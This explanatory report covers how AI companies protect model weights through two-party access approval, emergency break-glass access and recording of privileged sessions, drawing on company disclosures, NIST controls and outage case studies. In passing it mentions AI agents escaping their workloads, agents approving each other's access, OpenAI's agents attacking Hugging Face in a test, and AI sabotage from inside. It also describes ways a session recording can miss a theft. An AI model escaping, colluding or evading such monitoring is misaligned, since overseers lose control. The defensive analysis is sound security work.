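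Anthropic doesn't say how long a grant lasts, how many people can request one, or how often approvers refuse. These figures would help outsiders judge how strict the system is. The company lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work in progress, which shows that a control can be in place and still have gaps, though it doesn't tie those exceptions to two-party control.

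OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends each access request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Policies can be strict or flexible, and storage that contains model weights requires multi-party approval. Grants for sensitive resources expire unless the user renews them. The post doesn't explain how renewal works. If it takes less scrutiny than a new request, a series of short grants can turn into standing access.

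AccessManager also helps people who can't find the right role, who tend to ask for a broad one that is sure to work. In 2024, OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest a specific role for the resource the user was looking for. Humans checked the suggestion when the user made the request, and again during approval if the role required it.

In August 2026, after its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges. Some therefore remained two years after the AccessManager post. That is not very surprising, since OpenAI had written in 2024 that research sometimes needs exceptions, with other controls to compensate. OpenAI gives no figures for how many it removed or how many are left.

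In 2026, the main concern was AI models rather than employees. An agent that escapes its own workload can use any standing privileges it finds in the surrounding systems, and it will find fewer if most privileges expire after half an hour. Someone still has to make sure that an agent cannot approve its own request or have another agent approve it.

All of these descriptions come from the companies themselves, so they are good evidence that both companies have such systems but weak evidence of how well the systems work. OpenAI's 2024 account concerns access to stored weights, but an engineer debugging a training node can reach weights in memory without opening the storage. Logging in to a training node therefore needs an equally strict policy.

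### The NIST control and the EU code

NIST Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, includes dual authorization, which requires two authorised people to approve an action before the system carries it out. The organisation chooses which privileged commands or other actions the control covers, so a company could apply it to every login on a training node or only to exports of the full weights. NIST also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

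US federal agencies must use this catalogue, but it is voluntary for most private companies. Anthropic reports that its security programme incorporates standards from the catalogue. It doesn't list the individual controls, but its two-party control closely resembles dual authorization.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They include protecting the most capable models against theft, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how OpenAI follows the code, and it also serves as the safety framework that California's frontier AI law requires. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. OpenAI also promises to regularly review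 who has access.

This is how one company has chosen to comply, which isn't evidence that the code requires a second approver. Another company might rely on different measures. The framework also sets no maximum length for a grant, so a company could match its description with access that lasts an hour or a month.

### How an attacker could still get in

The main benefit of a second approval is that one stolen account is no longer enough to gain access. If LastPass had required a colleague's approval at the moment of access, the attackers who broke into an employee's home computer would also have had to control or deceive that colleague. Anthropic says only that compromising any one account becomes "less likely to result in exposure to model weights".

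Someone who steals one engineer's account can still request access and hope for approval. This is most likely to work during a real outage, when approvers expect requests and see a familiar name and a genuine ticket. A short phone or video call to the engineer would expose many of these attempts, but it adds a minute or two and is easy to skip at three in the morning.

Two dishonest employees can defeat the rule completely, because one can ask and the other can approve. How likely this is depends strongly on the number of people who can take part. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each employee has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights:

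| People who can request and approve | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Reducing the group from 200 to 20 cuts the chance that it includes a thief by a factor of about nine, and the chance that it includes two by a factor of more than 90. Theft may be harder than the table suggests, because two dishonest colleagues may never find out about each other. It may also be easier, because a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee can deliberately look for a second. A company can also require the approver to come from another team, since close colleagues may find it easier to conspire, although an outside approver may not understand the request as well.

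Carelessness is probably a more common weakness than collusion. An approver can read every request when there are five a month, but at 50 a day will soon start approving them without reading, which adds delay but little protection. This is another reason to solve most faults without a login. The approver sees only what the engineer intends to do, so someone has to check afterwards what happened in the session.

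The approval service is itself a target. Anyone who steals the certificate authority's signing key can issue valid certificates without making a request, and anyone who can change the service's code can remove the approval step. The operator can keep the signing key in tamper-resistant hardware and require a second person to review code changes. OpenAI requires multi-party approval before code enters the deployment branch for its research infrastructure, and Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to sensitive code. The operator can also compare the nodes' login records with the list of approved requests to find logins that have no matching request and therefore bypassed the service.

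An approval rule does not stop people who can get access without asking for it, as an incident at Anthropic in 2026 shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get the model weights, so this was not a failure of two-party control, but Anthropic's earlier safety report had not considered the route they used as a source of risk.

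### The dispute over who counts as an insider

RAND's security level SL3 covers insiders. Anthropic's similarly named AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a separate standard with its own list of attackers. The version in force from 14 May 2025 distinguishes two kinds of insider risk. "Basic" risk comes from insiders who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" risk from those who have persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anthropic committed to protecting against basic insider risk only.

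The engineer in the example above would therefore count as a sophisticated insider, even if colleagues refused every request. Two-party control makes theft harder for such insiders, but the standard didn't guarantee that it would stop them. The previous version of the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic explains its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). ASL-3 was mainly meant to prevent a model from helping people with basic technical training build weapons such as biological ones. The company thought this danger would come from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they did not change the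 risk much. ASL-3 also applied to models that could automate some AI research. The main danger from those models was that an AI system would sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft.

This reasoning covers dishonest employees better than it covers stolen accounts. A commenter on a post by Habryka on the web forum LessWrong pointed out that criminal groups typically hack an insider and use that person's access. The standard did include organised cybercrime, and the commenter doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected from it if the exception covered a large share of the technical staff. Two-party control partly addresses this problem, because the criminals would still have to get past an approver. How much it helps depends on how carefully Anthropic's approvers work, which outsiders can't tell.

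Habryka himself was concerned with cloud companies. Anthropic runs its Claude models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and under ASL-3 it promised protection against corporate espionage teams. He argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy, because such a team inside one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. He thought the attack was unlikely, guessing a 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year, but he argued that the written promise still covered it.

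Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in all cloud environments, without exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton also said the May update addressed the concern. Another Anthropic employee, whom Habryka calls Holden, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. Holden read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, and cited a US government definition that he thought supported this reading.

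Habryka had understood the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threat model, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Holden doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He had thought the sophisticated category meant people with that access, and did not know why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights".

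The dispute is mainly about the difference between these two phrases. Many data-centre workers can get to the machines, but few have permission to read the weights. Anthropic kept its promise if the exclusion covers everyone who can reach the machines, though the promise then left out a great many people. If the exclusion covers only those with authorised access, Anthropic has to be able to stop the other data-centre workers. Holden thought they would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, though he was not confident. Another commenter noted that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this design. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access have often defeated such protections.

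The wording was unclear, and Holden said he would push for a clarification or revision. The dispute also shows a limit of approval by colleagues, because a technician at the cloud company doesn't need permission from Anthropic's approvers. An AI company that rents its machines therefore also depends on the provider's access rules. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders.

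### What changed in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set the safeguards required at each level and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections or replacing them with protections at least as strong. For more capable models, it no longer fixes a list of controls in advance, because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, the policy sets out what a developer should be able to argue convincingly about the remaining risk.

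One of the industry recommendations is much stricter about insiders than the 2025 standard was. It applies once AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. At that point, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the controls should restrict everyone, including the chief executive. The recommendation covers not only theft but also employees who misuse internal tools or secretly modify a model.

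Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation on its own. For the same level of capability, it plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the new policy and read it as requiring protection against insiders. That reading is too strong if it means that Anthropic must now be able to stop its most privileged staff. The July version, the latest discussed here, keeps the same division between plans and recommendations.

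Outside readers can't tell from the policy's main commitments whether two people must approve a debugging session. The clearest public statement is still the 2025 description of two-party control, together with the promise not to weaken the protections that include it.

### What it costs to wait for an approver

If the whole job stops while an engineer waits for approval, the monthly cost is

failures × share that need a login × waiting time × accelerators × price per accelerator-hour.

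For illustration, take 250 failures a month, of which 2% need a login, a wait of 20 minutes, 16,384 accelerators and a price of $2 an hour. Five failures then need a login, and the cost is

250 × 0.02 × ⅓ hour × 16,384 × $2 ≈ $55,000 a month.

These inputs are assumptions. The number of failures is realistic for a cluster of this size, since the Llama 3 run had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about 233 in 30 days. The 2% is a guess. Meta reported only three cases of significant manual intervention in that run, or 0.7% of the unplanned interruptions, and these may not all have involved a login. At 0.7%, the cost falls to about $20,000.

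At $2 an hour each, 16,384 accelerators cost about $23.6 million for 30 days, so even $55,000 of waiting adds only roughly 0.2%. The length of the wait affects this figure more than the other inputs do, because it can vary more. If the only approver is asleep and takes two hours to answer, the monthly cost of waiting rises to about $328,000. A company can avoid this by having approvers on duty at all hours, perhaps in different time zones.

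Most of the cost disappears if the operator restarts the job on a spare server while the approver decides, because only the removed server then stands idle. If the stack traces point to a group of eight servers, as in one of ByteDance's large jobs, the operator can remove all eight:

| What waits for the approver | Length of each wait | Accelerators idle | Cost of five waits a month |
|---|---|---|---|
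| The whole job | 2 hours | 16,384 | $328,000 |
| The whole job | 20 minutes | 16,384 | $55,000 |
| Eight removed servers | 20 minutes | 64 | $213 |
| One removed server | 20 minutes | 8 | $27 |

Keeping four spare servers idle, with eight accelerators each, would cost about $46,000 over 30 days at the same price, almost as much as the waiting they prevent. But the operator needs spares anyway for the other 245 failures, so the approval rule isn't responsible for their whole cost. Restarting also takes time, although a hung job usually has to restart whether or not anyone logs in.

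If the fault is in the software and reverting the code doesn't help, the whole job may still have to wait for the engineer. Approval is then likely to be a small part of the delay. ByteDance's engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one hang by hand, and a 20-minute wait for approval would have added less than a quarter to that time.

The engineer can also shorten the wait by requesting approval as soon as the automatic checks fail to find the cause. The approval service could then page a colleague while the engineer is still reading the records. If the records explain the fault, the engineer withdraws the request without logging in.

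## Emergency access when the normal approval route is down

The service that approves logins can fail at the same time as the training job. If it depends on the company's network and login system, a fault in either can leave engineers unable to request access to the machines they have to repair. Break-glass access lets them reach those machines without relying on the parts that failed.

### From fire alarms to hospital records

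Anyone can break the pane of glass over a fire alarm, but people rarely do it without a reason because it is conspicuous and someone has to replace the glass afterwards.

Hospitals applied the same idea to medical records in two situations. *Break-Glass* (2004), by the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee of medical-equipment trade associations, covers the first, in which the normal login fails or a user cannot complete it. In the second, the user can log in but is not authorized to open the record. A doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians sometimes need to bypass them. In American hospitals, according to the American Medical Association, the user has to enter extra login information and a specific reason before opening a restricted record, and security or compliance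 staff track each access.

An engineer who lacks permission can usually ask a colleague for approval. A training cluster therefore needs break-glass access mainly for times when the login or approval system itself has failed.

### How the emergency route works

A node that holds weights should stay locked when the login system fails, so it needs an emergency route. *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, a chapter by Google staff in an O'Reilly book, compares letting everyone in during a failure to an electronic door lock that opens in a power cut. People can escape, but a burglar can get in by cutting the power.

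An operator could use SSH certificates for emergency access, as it does for ordinary access. Every node stores the public key of a second certificate authority, which signs certificates only in emergencies. The private key stays on a smart card in a safe. To get access, two people take out the card, sign a certificate and log in. The node checks the signature with the public key it already has, so it doesn't need to contact another service.

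According to Google's guidance on recovery, emergency credentials cannot rely on single sign-on, the shared login for all of a company's services, because that login may be what has failed. Google also calls short-lived credentials a "time bomb" if the outage outlasts them. Suppose an operator issues emergency credentials in advance that last *L* days and replaces them every *R* days. If an outage begins just before a replacement is due, only *L* − *R* days remain, so *L* − *R* has to exceed the longest outage the operator plans for. Replacing a 37-day credential every 30 days always leaves at least a week. A smart card that signs certificates on demand avoids this problem, but the card doesn't expire, so its theft is more serious.

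The operator can keep the rule that two people must agree. Suppose five people each hold a card, any two cards are enough, and each person is reachable 80% of the time. The chance of reaching at least two of them is

1 − 0.2⁵ − 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 99.3%,

compared with 80% if one person held the only card. This assumes that the holders are unreachable for unrelated reasons. A network failure that also cuts off their phones would lower the figure, so the operator should agree in advance on a way to contact them that doesn't use its own network.

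*Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, recommends restricting the emergency route to very few people, generally only the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. For a company that normally ignores a computer's location when granting access, it also recommends allowing emergency access only from guarded, locked rooms. The guards and locks make up for the login checks that no longer work.

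Using the emergency route should always set off an alarm, even if the monitoring system is down. A safe can have its own alarm and phone line, and a numbered seal on the card's envelope shows whether anyone has opened it. Each node can also keep a local record and send it when the network returns. After the emergency, colleagues review what the engineers did. The operator also replaces the card and removes the old card's public key from every node, so that anyone who copied the credential can't use it later.

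### Google's locked safe

On 27 September 2012, Google's transport team emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on the company's buses had changed. The new password was in an internal password manager, which Google had built years earlier for a small group of administrators. So many people opened the manager at once that its main copy stopped responding. Traffic then moved to the backup copy, which failed the same way.

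The engineer on duty in New York had never dealt with a failure of the password manager, because it had not failed in five years. Restarting it required a smart card. Google kept these cards in safes at several offices, but not in New York, so the engineer called a colleague in Australia. The colleague could not open the safe there because its combination was stored in the password manager.

A colleague in California had memorised the combination of another safe and took out a card, but the service still would not start. The engineers in Australia spent an hour opening their safe with a power drill, and their cards produced the same error. After another hour, someone realised that the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was the right way up. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

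The password manager needed a card, the card was in a safe, and the safe's combination was in the password manager. Google could have removed this circular dependency by keeping the combination on paper somewhere else. But the engineers would still have lost the last hour, because they had not practised inserting the card. Google's later guidance therefore warns that people, rather than technology, may make an emergency tool useless.

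### Facebook's disconnected network

Facebook lost much more on 4 October 2021. According to the account it published the next day (Facebook, 2021), an engineer doing routine maintenance ran a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. A checking tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, then made the problem worse. Facebook had set each group of servers to withdraw from the internet if it could not reach the data centres. That is sensible when one location has a bad connection, but this time every location lost its connection and withdrew, so nobody could reach the servers even though they still worked. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says that from outside it looked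 as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all the data centres at once.

The engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was also down, for reasons Facebook does not give. Many of the internal tools the engineers needed to investigate the outage had stopped working because they relied on DNS, which relied on the network the engineers were trying to repair.

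Facebook resolved this circular dependency by sending people to the buildings. That took time because the buildings are hard to enter and the company had chosen equipment that is hard to modify even with physical access. Schneier (2021), in *Facebook Is Down*, repeated a rumour that employees' keycards had also failed because they had to contact an unreachable server. Facebook's own account doesn't mention this.

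Facebook acknowledges that its protection against unauthorised access slowed the recovery, and its post describes the tradeoff as worthwhile. The post is good evidence that hardening can prolong an outage, but it doesn't estimate how much time the protection added.

An AI company could create the same problem with a rule that locks a node whenever the node cannot reach the identity service, which checks who each user and machine is. If that service failed, every node would lock. The company can find such circular dependencies by listing everything an emergency login needs at each step, including the safe, the door and the phone numbers, and checking whether any of it depends on a system that the login might be needed to repair.

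### Practising the emergency route

A drill can reveal circular dependencies that nobody has listed. Google's *Emergency Response* describes how the company's engineers deliberately break their own systems and watch how they fail. Facebook also ran drills in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These drills helped engineers restore the load gradually after power use had dropped by tens of megawatts in individual data centres. But the company had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone.

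Google recommends setting a minimum interval between required exercises for each person, and making emergency tools resemble the everyday ones so that people under stress can rely on habit. A useful exercise for a training cluster would be to block the normal login on a few drained nodes and have the engineers on duty get in with the card from the safe, which would also test the alarm. Large operators interrupt long runs for planned work, which gives them regular chances to practise stopping and restarting a job.

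### How hospitals overused the exception

Hospitals have had the opposite problem, because their staff overused the exception route. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's electronic records and found that too many staff used the route, too often, for it to count as an exception. The log was too large to check for misuse, and the recorded reasons were little help because staff had often picked one from a ready-made list or written something uninformative.

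The study is evidence of overuse rather than snooping, since nobody can check the log to determine how many accesses were improper. Some staff gave informative reasons, which Rostad and Edsberg used to identify needs that the normal rules should have covered. The 2009 thesis reached a similar conclusion and proposed fitting access rules to how care actually proceeds.

Break-glass access can also become routine because a hospital makes it compulsory. *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025) describes the American version as a way to protect employees who are patients at their own hospital from curious co-workers. Some organisations require it for every patient. Staff then have to give a special reason for each ordinary visit, and because every visit sets off the alarm, reviewers can no longer use it to decide which ones to check.

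A training cluster has far fewer users than a hospital, and no patient is waiting, so its operator should find it easier to keep emergency access rare. But if approval takes 20 minutes and the emergency route takes two, an engineer at three in the morning will still be tempted to call the fault an emergency. Barrett and colleagues describe teams at Google that review the past week's break-glass uses in a weekly meeting, where people know the work well enough to notice an unusual one. They also link entries in the access log to a ticket or case number, which software can check more easily than free text. Barrett and colleagues write that if engineers keep breaking the glass for the same task, the normal tools probably need a safe way to do it.

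### What counts as an emergency in training

Lost money alone is a weak reason to bypass approval. At the $2 per accelerator-hour used in earlier examples, an idle cluster of 16,384 accelerators costs $32,768 an hour, or about $197,000 for a six-hour outage of the approval service. The company can calculate that loss, and the job can continue from its last checkpoint. But if an attacker copies the weights during the outage, the company cannot get them back. The case for break-glass access is much stronger when waiting causes further damage that nobody can undo.

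A failed identity service only partly justifies emergency access. The job may keep running for a while, but when it next restarts, the nodes may lack valid credentials to read the checkpoint. At the Llama 3 run's rate of one unplanned interruption every 3.1 hours, a job has an 86% chance of being interrupted at least once in six hours, assuming interruptions occur at random (1 − exp(−6/3.1)). The damage is mostly lost time, unless the failure also prevents the company from responding to an attack. But someone has to repair the service, and nobody can approve the repair through the service while it is down. The emergency credential should therefore give access to the identity service and not the training nodes.

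Corruption that spreads into the checkpoints can do permanent damage. Suppose the job saves a checkpoint every half hour and the storage system keeps the latest 20. Ten hours after a fault begins to corrupt the weights, the system deletes the last clean copy. If the operator notices after seven hours, they have three hours to stop the deletion. The operator can mostly avoid this emergency by also keeping one checkpoint a day that nobody can delete for a month. For the largest Llama 3 model, the weights in 30 such copies would take about 24 TB, and the rest of the training state would add more.

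Some processes have to stop immediately. Malicious code that sends out 28 MB per second would copy 34 GB, about two-thirds of the weights on one Llama 3 node, during a 20-minute wait for approval. An AI agent that attacks another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, also does more harm the longer it runs.

### Stopping without reading

Stopping a job, isolating a node and freezing storage don't require anyone to look at the weights. An engineer can stop a job by telling the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to nodes) to end it, and can isolate a node by closing its network ports at the switch. Freezing storage prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting checkpoints, and the engineer can do it without permission to open them.

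These can be separate commands, each with its own credential, much like the reviewed diagnostic commands that replace a shell. Barrett and colleagues recommend small administrative interfaces of this kind for emergencies as well. For a training cluster, the emergency rights could look like this:

| Emergency right | Can its holder read weights? | Damage if someone misuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a job | No | The job repeats the work since its last checkpoint |
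| Cut a node's power | No, if the credential allows no other management command | The node's memory and the evidence in it are lost |
| Isolate a node, or close the secure zone's outside connections | No | The job may hang, or staff lose contact with it |
| Stop the deletion of checkpoints | No | Storage gradually fills up |
| Restart the identity service from approved software | No | Logins fail during the restart |
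| Change accounts in the identity service | Possibly, by giving an account access to the nodes | An intruder gains lasting access |
| Log in to a running node as administrator | Yes | Someone copies or alters the weights |

The first five commands should work in one direction only. Someone with the emergency credential can close a connection, but reopening it requires ordinary approval. Someone who steals the credential can then disrupt training but can't open a path for stealing the weights. The command that stops a job should also prevent the system from writing a memory dump.

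Stopping a job by mistake is fairly cheap. If checkpoints are half an hour apart, a stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, and restarting may take another ten. On 16,384 accelerators, those 25 minutes cost about $14,000. A company can therefore let every engineer on duty stop a job immediately without approval, while keeping the credential for reading memory in a safe. This also reduces the conflict between the hospital and Facebook cases, because engineers can stop jobs quickly and need the slow route only for rare repairs.

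The stop commands still need limits. The command that disconnected Facebook's data centres caused a global outage without reading anyone's data. Barrett and colleagues suggest a separate rate limiter, a small independent program that must approve each change or reboot. In a training cluster, it could let one person isolate a few nodes but require two people to isolate a whole cluster. Closing the secure zone's outside connections is a useful exception, since it stops a leak from every node at once while letting the nodes communicate with each other.

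### Recoveries that need full rights

The main objection to this separation is that nobody can write a command for every failure in advance. The program that runs the narrow commands may itself be broken, or the identity service may fail in a way that a restart doesn't fix. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that when the narrow tools are not enough, the choice is between an emergency session with broad powers and direct access to credentials, and that in either case the log may not show in detail what the person did.

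Many of these repairs, however, are to machines that hold no weights, such as the servers for DNS, scheduling and identity. Engineers can have full rights there as long as they can't use those rights to reach the weights. The identity service is the difficult case, because its administrator could create an account with access to everything. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the decryption keys for checkpoints in a separate system run by different people. It should also compare the restored list of accounts with a protected copy from before the outage.

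Google's guidance describes a malicious insider who alters a backup and then forces the company to restore from it. An emergency gives that insider a good opportunity, so the restore software should check the backup's signature even when everyone is in a hurry.

If the broken machine is a training node, the operator can wipe it before anyone logs in. If the evidence in its memory matters, the operator can instead isolate the node and leave it running until the approval service is back. The job can continue on a spare node in the meantime.

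The hardest case is a job whose memory holds the only good copy of its recent work, for example because every recent checkpoint is damaged. If the last clean checkpoint is ten days old, repeating the work on 16,384 accelerators would cost about $7.9 million. Even then, the first thing to try is a reviewed program that writes the state from memory to a new encrypted checkpoint without showing it to anyone. If that fails, the operator can pause the job and wait for approval, which costs $32,768 an hour. Full emergency rights are justified only if the data in memory might be lost during the wait, perhaps because the cooling is failing.

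An operator may reasonably keep one credential for use when the normal approval route is down. It should be separate from the credentials for stopping jobs and require two holders to use it together, and the operator should rebuild every node where it has been used. Google warns in its guidance that accounts exempt from the normal means of revoking access are very attractive to attackers, so the operator also needs a tested way to disable this credential.

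## Recording and reviewing privileged sessions

When an engineer logs in to a node that holds real weights, with a colleague's approval or in an emergency, the operator can record the session. The session recording stores what the engineer typed, saw and ran, so other people can check whether the engineer did what the access request said. How useful the recording is depends on where the software makes it and whether anyone reviews it.

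### Three levels of recording

The simplest recording is the terminal stream, the text that appears on the engineer's screen. The proxy that carries every login can save this text and replay it later. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF*, a guide from a company that sells access software, notes that these recordings typically contain no passwords, because they capture what the terminal displays rather than what the user types. For the same reason, they reveal little about programs that print nothing or commands that the user has disguised. They are also hard to search automatically because the text is unstructured.

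A command record lists each program that starts, with its arguments. In Teleport's version, a small program in the kernel (the core of the operating system) collects the list, so it includes programs that a script starts. Each entry gives the user, time and process number. The list leaves out the programs' output, so a reviewer can see that an engineer opened a file but not what was in it.

The most detailed level of recording captures system events, such as disk activity and network connections. In Teleport's example, a user downloads a web page. One entry shows the download program starting, and a network entry ten milliseconds later shows the same process number and the address contacted, which ties the connection to a named person. But the sample network entry has no field for the amount of data sent. A connection that sent 1 KB would look the same as one that sent all 51 GB of weights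 on a Llama 3 node, so the operator also needs traffic counts from the network switches.

The command record and the system events are only as trustworthy as the node's kernel, which the node's administrators control. Trust in a terminal stream saved at the proxy depends on the people who run the proxy. Teleport's *Session Recording* calls recording at the proxy less secure, because the proxy has to decrypt every session, and an attacker with physical access to it could read the traffic and users' keys. That is a good argument for ordinary servers, but on a training node the bigger risk is probably that an engineer with administrator rights controls the software that is supposed to record them. An operator can record the terminal at the proxy and the commands and system events on the node, then check the records for discrepancies.

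### One debugging session at each level

Suppose an engineer gets approval to examine a stalled process on node 412. They list the running processes, take a stack trace, run a script called check-links that they brought with them, and log out. A reviewer would see roughly this:

| Step | Terminal stream | Command record | System events |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the processes | The whole list | The program's name and arguments | Little of interest |
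| Take a stack trace | The function names | The tracing program and the process it examined | Any file in which it saved the trace |
| Run check-links | "All links OK" | The script's name and any programs it started | Disk activity and one connection to a storage server |

The reviewer can easily judge the first two steps, but can't tell whether the script in the third tested the network links or copied part of the weights to a place from which someone could fetch them later. The message "All links OK" doesn't prove that the test ran, because the script's writer could make it print anything. A script that calls other programs leaves an entry for each of them, but a Python script can do all its work in a single process and leave one line. A connection to the storage server wouldn't stand out either, because the node contacts that address every day.

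The operator can close this gap by saving a copy of every script before it runs, along with a hash that lets the reviewer confirm that the saved copy is the one that ran. Alternatively, it can allow only scripts that a colleague has reviewed. The node's list of approved programs may not be enough, because it probably includes Python, which training jobs commonly use.

### Keeping the record out of the administrator's reach

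An administrator can stop the recording software, modify the kernel or edit the saved files. Red Hat's *Recording sessions*, the manual for a widely used version of Linux, warns that recordings of the root user (the account with full rights) "are not reliable" for this reason. Teleport gives a similar warning about its own product. The record therefore also has to be kept somewhere other than the node.

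If the node sends each event to another machine immediately, an engineer who stops the recorder can't remove what it has already sent, and the break in events can trigger an alert. Teleport offers this as synchronous recording, which ends the session if the software fails to record an event. In asynchronous mode, the recorder writes to its local disk and uploads the file when the session ends, which leaves time for someone to alter or delete it. Encrypting the file makes it harder to alter but doesn't prevent deletion.

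With synchronous recording, if the recording service is down, the rule that ends unrecorded sessions also locks out the engineers who have come to repair it. Emergency access therefore needs a separate recorder that doesn't rely on the failed systems. NIST's control catalogue includes a backup logging system of this kind, which may record less than the main one.

NIST notes that privileged users being audited may block the logging or change the records. Its catalogue of controls includes storing records on a physically separate system, using write-once media, and requiring two people to approve a deletion. For a training cluster, it makes sense to have a team that can't log in to the nodes manage the storage.

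Few of these defences are compulsory, even for cloud services that handle US government data. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists which NIST controls the government's approval programme requires. All three classes of service must protect and review their logs. Only the strictest class must store them on a separate system, and no class has to get two people's approval before deleting them.

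### NIST's session audit control

NIST's session audit control requires an organisation to be able to record, view, hear or log the content of a user's session in circumstances that the organisation defines. This can include keystrokes, visited websites and file transfers. An optional addition lets authorised people watch a session in real time.

The control requires organisations to consult legal counsel, because recordings can reveal personal information about staff. In its discussion of the control, NIST adds privacy and civil-liberties officials to those consulted. NIST also says that because recording can slow a system down, organisations switch it on in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a particular person.

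Recording every login to a node that holds real weights is better than recording only suspects, because the company may not suspect anyone until after a theft. It also treats all engineers the same, and the slowdown from recording matters little if the node has already been removed from the training job.

None of FedRAMP's three baselines includes session audit, so a cloud service can qualify for the strictest class without recording any sessions. A separate NIST control on remote access allows privileged commands only in a format that provides "assessable evidence". A good command record might meet this requirement without a screen recording.

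### Protecting the recordings

Engineers often print values while debugging, and everything they print goes into the terminal stream. Printing a million weights at ten characters each would add about 10 MB to it. The stream may also include API keys or training settings, and a password typed as part of a command also ends up in the command record. The recordings should therefore stay inside the secure zone, and reviewers should watch them there. The proxy can also cap how much text a session displays, as it does for the reviewed diagnostic commands.

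Software can hide some of the secrets in recordings. Citrix's *Session Recording* describes an AI scan that looks for API keys and network addresses and uses the surrounding text to tell them from harmless strings in the same format. Operators can add their own rules. Weights are harder to recognise because they look like other decimals, but a rule could hide every long block of numbers.

A filter may also hide the evidence that a reviewer needs. It is safer to redact only the copy that reviewers normally see and to keep the original encrypted. NIST similarly requires that software that summarises logs not alter the original content or the order of events.

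Red Hat's product requires administrator rights to open recordings, which keeps out most staff but not the administrators whose sessions were recorded. An AI company would do better to limit access to a small review team, require a second person's approval to open an unredacted original, and log each viewing. Teleport decrypts a recording when someone downloads it, so fewer people should be able to download recordings than to watch them.

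NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep its records, provided the period supports later investigations and meets legal requirements. A company may learn of a theft only months later, so it has reason to keep recordings for a long time, but any secrets they contain remain at risk until they are deleted. One compromise is to delete the terminal footage after some months and keep the command and network records for years. The company also has to keep the decryption keys for as long as the recordings.

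### Who watches 67 hours of footage

A company that records 100 privileged sessions a week, each 40 minutes long, produces about 67 hours of footage, enough to occupy nearly two full-time reviewers. Teleport says that customers with thousands of engineers can produce more than 5,000 hours a month. If a reviewer can watch 150 hours a month, watching 5,000 would take about 33 people. Teleport sells software that shortens the task, so it has an incentive to give a high figure, but this one is plausible.

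A locked-down training cluster may produce far less footage. If five failures a month need a login, as in the earlier cost example, and each session lasts 30 minutes, one person can watch all of it in two and a half hours. Fixing faults without a login therefore also makes it realistic to review every remaining session.

With more sessions, the company can review a random sample. Watching 10% of the 100 weekly sessions takes under seven hours, but any particular session has only a 10% chance of being watched. Sampling works better against a thief who needs several sessions. Someone who needs one on each of Llama 3's 16 pipeline stages has an 81% chance of being sampled at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If the reviewer has only a 50% chance of recognising the theft in each session watched, the chance of catching it falls to 56%. It makes sense to review every session that used administrator rights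 or ran an unknown script, and to sample the rest.

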